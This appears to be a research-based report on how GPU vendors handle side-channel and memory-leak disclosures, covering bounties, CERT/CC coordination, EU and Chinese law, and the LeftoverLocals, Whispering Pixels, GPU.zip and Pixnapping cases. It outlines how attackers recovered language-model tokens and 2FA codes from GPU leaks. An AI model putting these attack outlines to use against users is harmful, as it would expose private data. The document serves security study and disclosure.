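The public programme covers only two products: the CUDA Toolkit, which developers use to write programs for NVIDIA's GPUs, and the Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to a GPU. Its scope includes an interface to the driver, but not the chips. For the CUDA Toolkit, NVIDIA wants proof that an attacker can gain privileges, which most side channels don't allow. For the Container Toolkit, it excludes GPU telemetry visible to a container, because it regards this as a normal part of device access.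 Most of the attacks in the previous section would therefore probably earn nothing. Researchers can still report them to the unpaid programme, which covers every NVIDIA product but excludes attacks that need physical access to the victim's machine.

AMD's terms in April 2026 offered researchers $500 to $30,000, with the largest sums for hardware. The list of eligible products included the Radeon RX 9000 series of consumer graphics cards but not Instinct, AMD's line of data-centre accelerators. A researcher who found a leak in an Instinct chip would receive no money, and AMD would decide case by case whether to issue a CVE identifier and disclose the flaw.

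The score also affects the payment. AMD's guide price for a hardware flaw was $5,000 at a score of 6.9 and $15,000 at 7.0. Intel's maximum rose from $5,000 to $30,000 at the same threshold. A researcher and a vendor who disagree about the harm of a leak may therefore be arguing about money as well as risk, and the vendor makes the final decision on both the score and the payment.

Intel stopped paying for vulnerability reports in September 2026. According to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости*, its bug bounty programme had begun in 2017 and offered up to $100,000 for a critical hardware flaw. The replacement, also on Intigriti, offers named credit and legal protection but no money. Intel still asks researchers for a working demonstration and a CVSS 4.0 score. By 29 September the new programme had received 25 reports, and Intel's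 first response took less than 16 hours on average.

Intel gave no reason for suspending its paid bug bounty program (Downing, 2026, *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*). The suspension may not be permanent. Some of Intel's pages still mentioned rewards (Westphal, 2026, *Intel hat Belohnungsprogramm für Fund von Sicherheitslücken offenbar eingefroren*), and HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel leállította a pénzes bug bounty programját* (2026) reports that Intel is reviewing its criteria for payment. The same article says AMD has paused its own bounty, but AMD doesn't appear to have announced this.

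| | NVIDIA | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $150–$15,000 for two toolkits, nothing for other products | $500–$30,000 in April 2026; HardverFokusz.hu reports a pause since | None since September 2026; previously up to $100,000 |
| Permission to publish | Written permission on Intigriti; free discussion after a fix under the policy page | Written consent, even for out-of-scope reports | Written consent under the former paid terms |
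| GPUs in the paid programme | Software toolkits only | Radeon RX 9000, but no Instinct | Graphics products, until payment ended |
| CVSS version | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Deadline for a fix | None | None | None |

The other large designers take different approaches to paying for reports. Qualcomm opened an invitation-only programme in 2016 that paid up to $15,000. Apple raised its top award to $2 million in late 2025 for chains of flaws comparable to those in commercial spyware, which are far more serious than a leak of a model's layer count. Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty programme until 2027, according to *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* (Uko, 2026).

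Figures from the bounty platform HackerOne suggest that vendors have far more genuine flaws than they can fix. Antipov cites its finding that reports rose by 76% in the year to March 2026 while the proportion of useful ones stayed about the same. The backlog of confirmed but unrepaired flaws grew more than 21-fold. If these figures are typical, better filtering of invalid reports written with AI, the problem named in Uko's headline, won't be enough. A subtle timing channel that takes weeks to reproduce could easily end up at the back of the repair queue.

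The loss of bounties may matter less for side channels than for other flaws, because much of the research comes from universities, where a published paper helps a career more than a few thousand dollars would. The rules on permission to publish probably matter more to these researchers than bounties do.

### When many companies share a flaw

When a flaw affects several vendors, the researcher can write to each one separately, but the vendors may disagree about the severity, the fix or the publication date. A neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC can find the right contacts, pass information between companies and propose a common date.

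Householder and colleagues also recommend a coordinator when a vendor doesn't respond, the researcher and vendor are in dispute, or the researcher lacks the time or experience to manage the case. CERT/CC usually publishes 45 days after it first contacts a vendor, whether or not a patch exists, though it can change the date if circumstances justify it. The coordinator can't force anyone to repair a product, so its influence comes from its readiness to publish. Trail of Bits brought in CERT/CC for LeftoverLocals, which affected GPUs from several companies.

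*Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), published by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, advises vendors to build relationships before they need them, keep every party informed and prepare for an early leak. AMD's product security incident response team (PSIRT) belongs to FIRST, according to the company's *Security is a Priority* page.

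Shared designs lengthen embargoes because each company tests and releases fixes on its own schedule, and the embargo tends to last until the slowest is ready. Arm, for example, designs Mali GPUs but doesn't sell finished chips. It supplies the design and driver to chip makers, who adapt them and sell chips to phone makers, who make further changes. The same flaw may then need a separate update for each phone model.

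Project Zero reported five flaws in Arm's Mali driver in June and July 2022, and Arm released fixes by August. In November, Project Zero's Ian Beer wrote in *Mind the Gap* that every Mali device the team had tested was still vulnerable. Arm had met its deadline, but attackers could use the published fixes to find the flaws in unpatched phones.

A longer embargo would have given phone makers more time, but it would also have been harder to keep. If each of ten companies has a 2% chance of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Spectre and Meltdown, two processor side channels that affected chips from several designers, were under embargo from June 2017 to January 2018. The companies published six days early because outsiders had begun to work out the flaws from changes to the Linux kernel. They hadn't included CERT/CC in the embargo, and it first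 advised users to replace their processors, then withdrew the advice.

### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is one of two legal regimes that can override an embargo. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report some flaws to the authorities. The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, so it should apply to accelerators and their drivers, including products already on sale before that date.

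When a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

A side channel that researchers have demonstrated only in a laboratory doesn't trigger this duty. The Act defines a flaw as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude flaws found through good-faith testing. The manufacturer may report such a flaw voluntarily.

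The duty might not apply to side channels even when criminals use them. An attacker who times reads of their own memory doesn't break into the victim's files or crash the victim's program, so reliable evidence of the attack may never exist. The Act is much better suited to driver bugs that let an attacker take over a machine.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and publish information about the flaws they fix. This could make it harder for a vendor to fix a low-scoring leak quietly, although a release note might be enough to comply. The duty to publish applies once an update is available, so it does little to inform the public about a side channel that the vendor has decided not to patch.

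China's rules go further because they also cover flaws that nobody has exploited. Since September 2021, companies that provide network products in China, including hardware and software, have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The rule can therefore cover a side channel that has only been demonstrated in a laboratory. How it applies to a foreign chip designer with customers in China is less clear.

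The rule weakens the secrecy of an embargo. If a coordinator tells a Chinese phone maker about a GPU flaw that affects its products, the phone maker may have to inform the ministry within two days, months before a fix is ready. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso argue in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that the ministry's system passes reports to bodies with links to China's intelligence services. If the coordinator left the phone maker out, the phone maker's customers would have no patch when the flaw became public.

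China's rules generally bar researchers from publishing a flaw before the vendor has a fix. They also forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's provider. A researcher in Beijing can report a flaw to NVIDIA, but the wording appears to prohibit asking CERT/CC for help if NVIDIA doesn't reply.

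## What happened when seven GPU vendors had to respond to one flaw?

LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969) is an unusually well-documented case of several GPU vendors handling one flaw under a shared embargo. Tyler Sorensen of Trail of Bits discovered that some GPUs let one program read what another had left in local memory. The disclosure involved NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, Arm, Intel, Qualcomm and Imagination Technologies, a British company that designs GPUs for other firms' chips. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination leaked data. When the embargo ended in January 2024, AMD had no fix of its own ready, and two years later it was still extending its fix to more products.

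### How one program read another's local memory

A GPU usually runs one GPU kernel to completion before it starts the next, even if the two belong to different users. Each kernel gets some local memory when it starts. On the vulnerable GPUs, nothing reliably cleared that memory between kernels, so a new kernel could read the previous one's data.

Sorensen tested for the flaw with two programs. A "writer" filled local memory with a known number, such as 123. A "listener" then copied the contents of local memory to global memory, where an ordinary program could examine them. If the writer's number appeared in the copy, the GPU was leaking. The listener's kernel took fewer than ten lines of code and needed no special privileges.

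The main demonstration used AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT graphics card. It has 84 compute units, each with 64 kilobytes of local memory, so one run of the listener could collect

84 × 65,536 bytes ≈ 5.5 MB.

The victim was chatting with a language model that had 7 billion weights in about 33 layers. Each layer passes new data through local memory, and 33 × 5.5 MB is about 181 MB, the amount Trail of Bits says an attacker could collect per query. "Query" here therefore seems to mean one pass through the model, which produces one token.

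A model of this size takes up several gigabytes, so the leaked 181 MB is only a small part of it. But about 80 MB of that was weights, which was enough for the attacker to recognise a publicly available model and download it instead of stealing the rest. The attacker then needed only the data that changed with each token.

The model's last layer contains that data in a compact form. It computes a score for every possible next token by multiplying a table of weights *W* by a list of numbers *h*, which the earlier layers have calculated from the conversation so far:

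scores = *Wh*.

In the demonstration, *W* was about 128 MB, far too large for local memory, but the attacker already had it from the download. The list *h* was only about 4 KB. Fast GPU code keeps such a list in local memory because it uses the same numbers many times, so the attacker could copy all of it, repeat the multiplication and get the victim's next token. The researchers found the list by searching the leaked data for 4 KB of numbers with zeros on either side, a pattern that marked the last layer nearly every time.

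The stolen text contained some mistakes. The attacker recorded a token twice if the listener ran twice before the model's next step, and missed one if the listener ran too late. Sometimes a damaged copy of *h* produced a related word, such as "Facebook" in a text that mentioned Google and Amazon. Trail of Bits published an example of a reconstructed reply but no error rate, so the attack's accuracy is hard to compare with that of the timing attacks described earlier.

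### What the attacker needed

The attack required co-residency and a public model, and the listener had to run while the victim was using the model. If a company ran a private model, the attacker could still copy *h* but would not have the *W* needed to turn it into words.

The researchers also changed the victim's chatbot software, llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models. At the time, llama.cpp stored partial results in local memory instead of the whole list. They replaced its multiplication routine with one that followed the usual practice for fast GPU code. They say a more complex calculation would have worked on the original routine, but they didn't demonstrate it. The experiment therefore shows that the GPU leaked, but not that an attacker could have read conversations from the version of llama.cpp people were using.

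Trail of Bits observed the leak on Linux servers with several users, including between containers, and on Windows and Mac computers. Large cloud providers were probably safer because they rarely let customers share a GPU without partitioning it, but the researchers could not confirm this. On phones, a malicious app could read leaked data only if it was on the screen beside the victim's app or the user switched quickly between them. Web pages appeared unable to exploit the leak because browsers clear local memory before a page's GPU code can read it.

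Nobody can say whether criminals have used LeftoverLocals. GPUs don't log reads of leftover memory, and the attack hardly slows the machine.

### From the report to publication

Trail of Bits sent its report to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. By 11 September, CERT/CC had begun contacting vendors and set a preliminary publication date of 11 December, about twice its usual 45 days. On 22 November, after vendors had asked for more time, Trail of Bits postponed publication to 16 January 2024, 130 days after it sent the report, although it says it gave vendors 125 days.

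The table combines the dates in Trail of Bits' timeline with those in a copy of CERT/CC's vendor list kept by Vulners, a vulnerability database.

| Vendor | Reply | Position at publication |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Acknowledged the report on 14 September 2023 | Still vulnerable, mitigations planned |
| Qualcomm | Acknowledged the report on 15 September 2023 | Firmware patch for some devices |
| NVIDIA | Statement on 29 September 2023 | Not affected |
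| Arm | Statement on 5 December 2023 | Not affected |
| Apple | Statement on 13 January 2024 | Newest chips fixed, at least one older laptop still vulnerable |
| Imagination | Statement on 17 January 2024 | Fix released to customers in December 2023 |
| Intel | None received by Trail of Bits | Not affected, according to CERT/CC |

CERT/CC contacted Apple on the day it received the report, but Apple took four months to answer, despite several attempts to reach it. Three days before publication, Apple said that its M3 and A17 processors contained fixes. The A17 went on sale about two weeks after the report, so Apple may already have been working on the problem. Trail of Bits had retested two older devices on 10 January. An iPad Air with an A12 chip appeared to be patched, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still leaked. Apple didn't tell the researchers which other devices it had patched, so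 they couldn't tell most owners of older Apple devices whether they were safe.

Trail of Bits had tested one Imagination Technologies GPU, in a Motorola phone, and found only zeros in local memory. On 14 January, two days before publication, Google reported that it had seen the leak on other Imagination GPUs. Imagination now lists every driver release up to version 23.2 as affected. It had supplied the repaired version, 23.3, to its customers in December, but CERT/CC lists 14 January as the date it notified the company. It is unclear how Imagination came to fix the flaw a month before that date.

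The Imagination case shows that one clean test is weak evidence about a vendor's other chips. Trail of Bits acknowledged that this also limits its results for NVIDIA and Intel. NVIDIA's answer is more convincing because the company did its own investigation, and earlier researchers had already alerted it to such leaks. In *CUDA Leaks* (2013), for example, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani ran a program that reserved more registers than an NVIDIA GPU could provide. The driver used global memory for the rest, and in two runs the program read 64 KB that another program had left there.

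On three devices with Arm GPUs, the listener read nonzero data, but never the value the writer had stored. Arm analysed the test and concluded that the data came from the listener's own process.

Microsoft told CERT/CC that the behaviour was "by design" and closed the case. CERT/CC lists Microsoft as not affected, but Trail of Bits had observed the leak on a Windows 11 computer with an AMD graphics card. Microsoft's answer probably meant only that it saw nothing to fix in its own software. Someone checking the list could easily conclude, wrongly, that no Windows computer was affected.

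### What CERT/CC and Khronos contributed

CERT/CC spared the researchers from finding and chasing dozens of companies. Vulners' copy of CERT/CC's list has 31 vendors, many of which make software rather than chips. Including these vendors helped some users directly. Google prepared ChromeOS releases with mitigations for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs and scheduled them for publication day. Keshri (2023) opened Red Hat's tracking entry, *CVE-2023-4969 hw*, on 4 December, so Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, also knew in advance.

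The list was less useful as a guide to who was vulnerable. At publication, CERT/CC classed five vendors as affected, six as not affected and the other 20 as unknown. The machine-readable version doesn't list Qualcomm as affected, even though the accompanying text describes Qualcomm's GPUs as vulnerable. An automated tool that relied on this version would have missed a vendor with a confirmed flaw. CERT/CC last updated its public note on 17 January 2024, so the note doesn't include the fixes AMD has released since.

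The Khronos Group, an industry body that publishes the OpenCL and Vulkan standards for programming GPUs, joined the disclosure on 22 September. It put the researchers in touch with people at several affected vendors and discussed with them how standards and tests might prevent such leaks. Trail of Bits disclosed that Sorensen was already an invited member of Khronos, sponsored by Google.

The Vulkan standard already requires GPU software to respect the operating system's rules on which processes can see each other's memory. Trail of Bits reported that several vendors' products broke this requirement, and it knew of no portable test suite that would have caught the problem. Khronos said it was exploring changes to its specifications and to the tests that products must pass. Such a test could be very simple, since Sorensen's writer and listener programs already do most of what it would need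 to do.

### What the embargo failed to achieve

The embargo worked for Imagination's direct customers and some Qualcomm devices, and the extra 36 days probably helped. It did much less for AMD's users. Trail of Bits published working demonstration code while AMD was still planning its response. At the time, AMD expected to release mitigations in March 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Data Exposed to ‘LeftoverLocals’ Attack via Vulnerable AMD, Apple, Qualcomm GPUs*.

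Until then, users could stop sharing GPUs or change their software so that every GPU kernel overwrote its local memory before finishing. Few could realistically make that change. The relevant code is often deep inside third-party libraries, and a compiler may remove the overwriting step because the program never uses the result.

One of AMD's Linux drivers, part of the open-source Mesa project, already tried to clear local memory. But Trail of Bits found that it launched a separate GPU kernel to do this, so an attacker's kernel could get into the queue between the victim's kernel and the clearing kernel. To be safe, the GPU has to finish the computation and clear the memory as a single step, with no other kernel running in between.

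### AMD's fix arrived slowly and is off by default

AMD's remedy for LeftoverLocals is an opt-in mode that stops processes from running in parallel. AMD offers the same mode for uncleared registers, and its description of the mode mentions clearing registers but not local memory.

AMD expects the mode to slow down GPUs that would otherwise run several processes at once, by an amount that depends on the number of processes. Clearing the registers adds a smaller slowdown. AMD gives no figures for either.

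An operator who shares a GPU among many users benefits most from the mode but also loses the most speed. Leaving it off suits most people who use a GPU alone, because they need the protection less, even though the mode would slow them down little. On a shared server, however, users remain exposed unless the administrator has read AMD's bulletin, installed the right driver and enabled the mode despite the slowdown. Trail of Bits' tests suggest that NVIDIA and Intel clear local memory automatically, so their users don't have to make this choice.

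AMD published its LeftoverLocals bulletin on 16 January 2024 and revised it eleven times by July 2025. The revisions show how far apart the fixes for different products were:

- AMD began releasing mitigations in May 2024, two months later than it had first planned. They included a driver that protects virtual machines sharing an Instinct MI300X.
- The equivalent update for the older Instinct MI210 came out on 9 June 2025. In May 2024, Keshri had noted that AMD was aiming to release a host driver that July. If this was the MI210's driver, it was about eleven months late.
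- The Radeon RX 7000 series, which includes the card from the demonstration, got its Windows driver on 5 June 2025, almost 17 months after publication.
- For the Windows drivers of the older RX 5000, RX 6000 and Vega cards, AMD gave only a target of October 2025.

Some of these targets slipped again. In October 2025, AMD updated its bulletin on uncleared registers, moving the target for the Vega cards to December. In February 2026, it added drivers for its embedded processors, which go into industrial equipment and other specialised devices, with a release date of 31 January 2026. The same revision still listed October 2025 as the target for the RX 5000 and RX 6000 drivers on Windows, with no release date. AMD may have released them without updating the table, but an owner couldn't tell from the bulletin.

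A longer embargo would not have solved this problem. If Trail of Bits had waited for AMD to fix all its products, the flaw would have stayed secret for more than two years, and users of other vendors' chips would not have been told why they needed to update. AMD could more realistically have aimed to have the driver for shared data-centre chips ready by publication day, since strangers are most likely to share a GPU on those chips.

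### The same mistake in registers

*Whispering Pixels* (Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert, 2024) came out on the day the embargo on LeftoverLocals ended. It showed that GPUs from Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm had a similar leak because they did not clear registers before a new program used them. LeftoverLocals had not affected NVIDIA's GPUs.

The researchers recovered text from GPT-2, an early language model by OpenAI, on an NVIDIA RTX 2070. They targeted the model's first step, which converts each token into 768 numbers and adds another 768 that represent its position in the text. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, so this step has only

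50,257 × 1,024 ≈ 51 million

possible results. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate them in advance and look up the leaked numbers. Sixteen consecutive values were enough to identify a token and its position.

Pustelnik and colleagues found no wrong or missing tokens in their reconstructions. The lookup took 22.5 seconds per token on a desktop computer, or nearly 40 minutes for a 100-token prompt, but the attacker could run it after collecting the data. As with LeftoverLocals, the attacker had to know which model was running and have a copy of it. The attack took more skill than LeftoverLocals because ordinary compilers don't produce code that reads uncleared registers, so the researchers had to edit the GPU's machine code by hand.

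The researchers told Apple and NVIDIA in July 2023 and Qualcomm in August. All three reproduced the problem and said they were working on fixes. The researchers don't list AMD among the companies they notified. AMD published a bulletin about its own GPUs on 13 August 2024, seven months after the paper, under the identifier CVE-2024-21969. The bulletin credits the researchers with a public paper, whereas AMD credited coordinated disclosure for LeftoverLocals. AMD may therefore have learned of the problem only when it became public.

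AMD describes the flaw as a leak of "left-over pixel data". The paper covers pixels, but also image-recognition networks and language models. A customer who runs AI models on AMD chips could reasonably conclude from AMD's description that the flaw affects only graphics.

### Global memory and later leaks

The flaw that left global memory uncleared in AMD's Linux drivers, CVE-2024-36353, was simpler to fix. The corrected driver clears the memory without a special mode, so users only have to install the update. Sorensen reported the flaw with Reese Levine of UC Santa Cruz and Adelin Travers of Trail of Bits, and Fabian Rauscher and Daniel Gruss also reported it. AMD believes that products using ROCm, its software for AI and scientific computing, were not affected, so most of its data-centre customers probably weren't either.

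The fix was in version 6.10 of the Linux kernel, released in July 2024, but AMD didn't publish its bulletin until 25 February 2025. For seven months, anyone could study the repaired code and work out the flaw, while most users had no notice that they needed the fix. AMD's packaged Linux driver for Radeon cards got the fix on 21 May 2025, and embedded processors got theirs on 31 July.

Vendors have since disclosed similar flaws. Imagination Technologies listed one that leaks register contents from secure workloads to ordinary ones. In May 2026, AMD disclosed CVE-2026-0427, in which GPU firmware doesn't properly clean up shared registers. An administrator of one virtual machine could read or alter another virtual machine's register data, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-0427* (2026). The affected products include the Instinct MI210 and MI300X. AMD had already released protection between virtual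 machines for both chips in response to LeftoverLocals.

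## Why do some side channels get no CVE, score or patch?

Before a vendor scores or patches a leak, it has to decide whether the leak is a vulnerability. AMD and NVIDIA are CVE Numbering Authorities, so they make that decision for their own chips. If a vendor decides that a leak is not a vulnerability, the leak usually gets no CVE, severity score or patch, even if the vendor accepts the researchers' measurements.

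Whether a side channel gets a CVE, score or patch depends on the product's threat model, which is the vendor's statement of which attackers and attacks the product should withstand. Reading another program's memory violates the isolation that the driver is supposed to maintain. But a program that only notices its own memory reads slowing down may not have violated any isolation, because vendors rarely promise that programs sharing a chip won't affect each other's speed.

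AMD's GPU notices fit this distinction well. AMD issued CVE identifiers for the data its GPUs left in local memory, registers and global memory. It issued none for three reports of GPU side channels: an attack from a web browser in March 2024, Memory DisOrder in January 2026 and a set of timing channels in February 2026. Memory DisOrder infers what other programs are doing from changes in the order of memory operations. It affects GPUs from AMD, Apple and NVIDIA, according to CyberInsider's *AMD chips exposed to new memory disorder side channel attack*. The distinction isn't absolute, because in July 2025 AMD issued four identifiers for Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of timing flaws in its CPUs.

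### Six GPU vendors and no patch for GPU.zip

*GPU.zip* concerns image compression that a GPU performs without any request from software. Vendors treat their compression methods as trade secrets. Compression reduces memory traffic by an amount that depends on the image. On AMD's Ryzen 7 4800U, a laptop chip, the researchers' test program generated about 9 MB of memory traffic per frame when it drew an all-black image and 1,214 MB when it drew random noise. Each frame took 27.9 milliseconds to draw for the black image and 37.4 for the noise.

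A malicious web page can use this difference to read another site. It embeds the site in a frame, which the browser displays but doesn't let the page read. The page can still apply visual filters to the frame, and it uses them to isolate one pixel and expand it into a large pattern that is repetitive or noisy, depending on the pixel's colour. The page infers the colour from how long the pattern takes to draw, then moves on to the next pixel.

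The researchers used this method to steal a Wikipedia username in Chrome. It took 30 minutes in one experiment and 215 minutes in another, according to SecurityWeek's *New GPU Side-Channel Attack Allows Malicious Websites to Steal Data*.

In March 2023 the *GPU.zip* researchers told AMD, Apple, Arm, Intel, NVIDIA and Qualcomm about the channel, and sent Google their attack on Chrome. One GPU vendor replied that the side channel was outside its threat model, and another that software should deal with it. The paper doesn't name them, but Intel later told SecurityWeek that the root cause was "not in our GPUs but in third party software", while adding that it hadn't seen the full paper. The researchers reported that by September 2023 no GPU vendor had committed to a patch and Google was still deciding what to do.

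The vendors had a reasonable case at the time for not changing their GPUs. The attack was slow, and it worked only in browsers that load embedded sites with the user's login cookies, allow these filters on them and render the filters on the GPU. Chrome met all three conditions, but Firefox and Safari didn't. Websites can also refuse to let other sites embed them, and most sensitive ones already did. Making a small change to a website or browser therefore seemed much easier than changing nearly every modern GPU. But this case depended on the browser remaining the only practical way to use the channel.

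### Pixnapping used the same channel on Android

In 2025, researchers published Pixnapping, which exploits GPU.zip from an ordinary Android app. The app needs no special permissions, though the victim has to install and open it. It proceeds in four steps:

1. The malicious app asks Android to open another app, such as a messaging or banking app, which then draws its contents on the screen.
2. It places semi-transparent windows on top to isolate the pixels it wants.
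3. It applies Android's blur effect to them.
4. It measures how long the blur takes, which depends on the pixel's colour because of the GPU's compression.

The researchers tried to steal 100 login codes from Google Authenticator on each of four Google phones. The codes have six digits and normally change every 30 seconds. *Hackers can steal 2FA codes and private messages from Android phones* quotes the paper as saying that the attack recovered the whole code in 73% of trials on the Pixel 6, 53% on the Pixel 7, 29% on the Pixel 8 and 53% on the Pixel 9. It took an average of 14.3 seconds on the Pixel 6 and about 25 seconds on the other three. On Samsung's Galaxy S25, the signal was too noisy for the researchers to finish within 30 seconds.

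Larger areas of the screen are much harder to steal. Particle News' *Researchers unveil Pixnapping Android attack that steals onscreen data in seconds* reports a theft rate of 0.6 to 2.1 pixels per second. At the faster rate, an area of 100 by 100 pixels would take about 80 minutes. Pixnapping is therefore most dangerous for short secrets that appear in a predictable place on the screen.

Google handled this report very differently from how the GPU vendors handled GPU.zip. After the researchers contacted Google in February 2025, the company rated the flaw High and assigned it CVE-2025-48561, according to ITPro's *This new Android attack could let hackers swipe 2FA codes*. A September patch limited how apps could use some of the features involved, but the researchers then got around it by changing the attack's timing. Google told The Hacker News, in *Pixnapping Android Flaw* (2025), that the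 patch was partial, that a second would follow in December and that it had seen no criminal use of the attack.

A personal blog post, *GPU.zip and Pixnapping*, says the December update contained the full fix. This is weak evidence that the attack no longer works, and phones that no longer receive updates wouldn't have the fix. Google also declined to fix a related trick that reveals which apps are on a phone. As of October 2025, no chip vendor had provided a remedy for the underlying GPU channel, and none appears to have announced one since.

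Pixnapping weakens the argument that the vendors could safely leave fixing GPU.zip to browsers. Because the hardware still leaked, Google had to patch a second piece of software, and any other program that lets an attacker draw over someone else's pixels could also need a patch. Still, the vendors were right that software could block particular attacks, as Google's patches tried to do.

### Vendors' reasons and researchers' replies

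Vendors have good reasons to limit a threat model. No chip can withstand every attacker, and with a clear boundary, customers know when they need a stronger product. AMD's SEV-ES, for example, encrypts a virtual machine's memory and registers, but AMD did not design it to withstand a fully malicious hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). When researchers reported PowerHooK, an attack in which the hypervisor extracts parts of an encryption key from power readings, AMD said that a malicious hypervisor was already outside SEV-ES's threat model.

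Researchers reply that a chip's uses can change faster than its threat model. GPU designers once had to worry mainly about programs the computer's owner had chosen to install. Now WebGPU, a browser feature for fast computation, gives websites access to the GPU. Lukas Giner, who worked on the 2024 browser attack, told SecurityWeek that browsers let any site use the GPU without asking the user. His team suggested a permission prompt like the one for cameras and microphones. Developers of Chromium, the project Chrome is based on, answered that asking users to make security decisions they don't understand adds friction without making them safer.

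#### Constant-time code

Vendors often tell programmers to write constant-time code, which performs the same operations and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. This is good advice for cryptography because the programmer knows which values are secret, information the chip lacks. Cryptographers have used the method for years. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026) recommends it, along with avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets.

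GPU.zip is the best counterexample to the claim that software can prevent these leaks by running in constant time. After a similar pixel-stealing attack in 2013, browser developers rewrote their filters to be constant-time, but the GPU's compression made the timing depend on the pixels again. The GPU compresses images automatically, so programmers couldn't choose not to use compression.

Programmers also need to know which operations take longer. Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, studied the part of NVIDIA's GPUs that fetches data from memory. It reads from on-chip memory divided into 32 banks. When several threads want different words from the same bank, the GPU has to serve them in turn. On the A100 and H100, if *b* is the number of different words requested from the busiest bank, the extra delay is

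2(*b* − 1) clock cycles.

If 32 threads each request a different word from the same bank, the delay is 62 cycles. Earlier researchers had measured this delay only for local memory. Han and Talbot found the same delay when a program reads global memory through the cache, and they used it to recover a full encryption key. A careful programmer who relied on the earlier measurements could have missed it.

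AI models add another difficulty. To hide the lookup that helped reveal users' words on Apple's M1, a language model would have to read its entire token table every time. For Llama 3.2 1B, with about 128,000 rows of 2,048 two-byte numbers, that means

128,000 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 524 MB

per token, instead of 4 KB. The model already reads about 2 GB of weights per token, so this would increase its memory reads by roughly a quarter. That is expensive but possible. Hiding the length of an answer costs much more, because the server would have to make every answer as long as the longest. If answers averaged 200 tokens and the longest had 2,000, the server would do about ten times as much work.

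#### Known techniques

AMD often replies that a reported attack is a new way to use a known weakness. It made this argument about PowerHooK and in its notice *SNPeek*, about an open-source toolkit for finding side channels in encrypted virtual machines. Giving every new paper about an old weakness its own CVE would make customers read dozens of entries with the same advice, when a CVE should tell them that there is something new to fix.

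Two attacks can belong to the same family and need different defences. Han and Talbot's attack recovers encryption keys from timing, as earlier attacks on GPUs had done, but it uses delays that nobody had exploited before. They write that behaviour beyond the known channels is "untested, not safe". They also sent data secretly between two programs under MPS, and this channel sped up with the hardware, from 20 million bits per second on the V100 to 44 million on the newer H100. NVIDIA could fairly answer that MPS never provided strong isolation, but that is an argument about the threat model, not about whether the channel is new.

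Toolkits can also make a known attack more serious. SNPeek automates much of the measurement and analysis, so an attack that once took a specialist months may take someone else much less time. The risk to customers may therefore have increased even if AMD is right that the technique is familiar.

#### Physical access

Vendors commonly exclude attacks that require physical access to the chip, because designers can't reasonably prevent everything an attacker with a laboratory and unlimited time could do, and most customers don't face such an attacker. SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that AMD declined to treat one of these attacks as a vulnerability in February 2026. The attack recovered a reprogrammable chip's encrypted configuration by reading light from the back of the chip.

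Excluding physical attacks is harder to defend when the customer distrusts the machine's owner. AMD sells SEV-SNP, a successor to SEV-ES, to customers who want to protect their data from the company hosting their virtual machines, and that company has physical access to the machines. Physical attacks also vary widely in difficulty, from opening a chip to holding an antenna a metre away.

A vendor can still patch against an attack that its threat model excludes. AMD says in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that a physical attack on SEV-SNP was outside the threat model, but it provides firmware updates as an extra layer of protection. The first came out in December 2025.

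#### The cost to other users

A fix can also slow down devices whose users were never at risk. If AMD turned off image compression, memory traffic would increase for every user, including those who never visit a malicious site or share their GPU. On a phone, this could also shorten battery life. A vendor might reasonably decide that this harm outweighs the risk of a slow attack on a few secrets.

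A GPU could let a browser or banking app turn off compression for a sensitive window while leaving it on for games. AMD's optional mode for clearing registers already lets customers trade speed for protection. GPU.zip notes that programmers can avoid older compression leaks by disabling compression for secret data. A similar switch for the GPU's automatic compression would answer most of the objection about performance, but chips already on sale might not be able to support one.

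### AMD's briefs without a CVE

AMD publishes more about these decisions than many vendors do. Its security bulletins normally announce new CVEs, while its security briefs cover reports without a CVE or add to earlier guidance. AMD says a brief isn't necessarily an admission that its products are affected. Between March 2024 and June 2026 it published 41 briefs, 39 of them without a CVE. Many of the briefs concerned side channels in CPUs.

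AMD-SB-6011, AMD's brief on the browser attack, identifies the paper by researchers in Graz and Rennes but leaves the severity blank, according to Vulners' *WebGPU Browser-based GPU Cache Side-Channel*. A malicious site could infer the timing of a user's keystrokes or recover an encryption key from the GPU, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Shows Risks of Browsers Giving Websites Access to GPU*. The user only had to stay on the site for several minutes.

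The researchers' two basic techniques worked on all eleven cards they tested, nine from NVIDIA and two from AMD. AMD replied that it did "not believe that any exploit against AMD products is demonstrated". AMD may have meant that the researchers had measured the cache on its cards without using it to steal anything. But a customer who read only AMD's brief could conclude that the techniques don't work on AMD's GPUs. The researchers said that NVIDIA, Mozilla and the Chromium developers didn't plan to act either.

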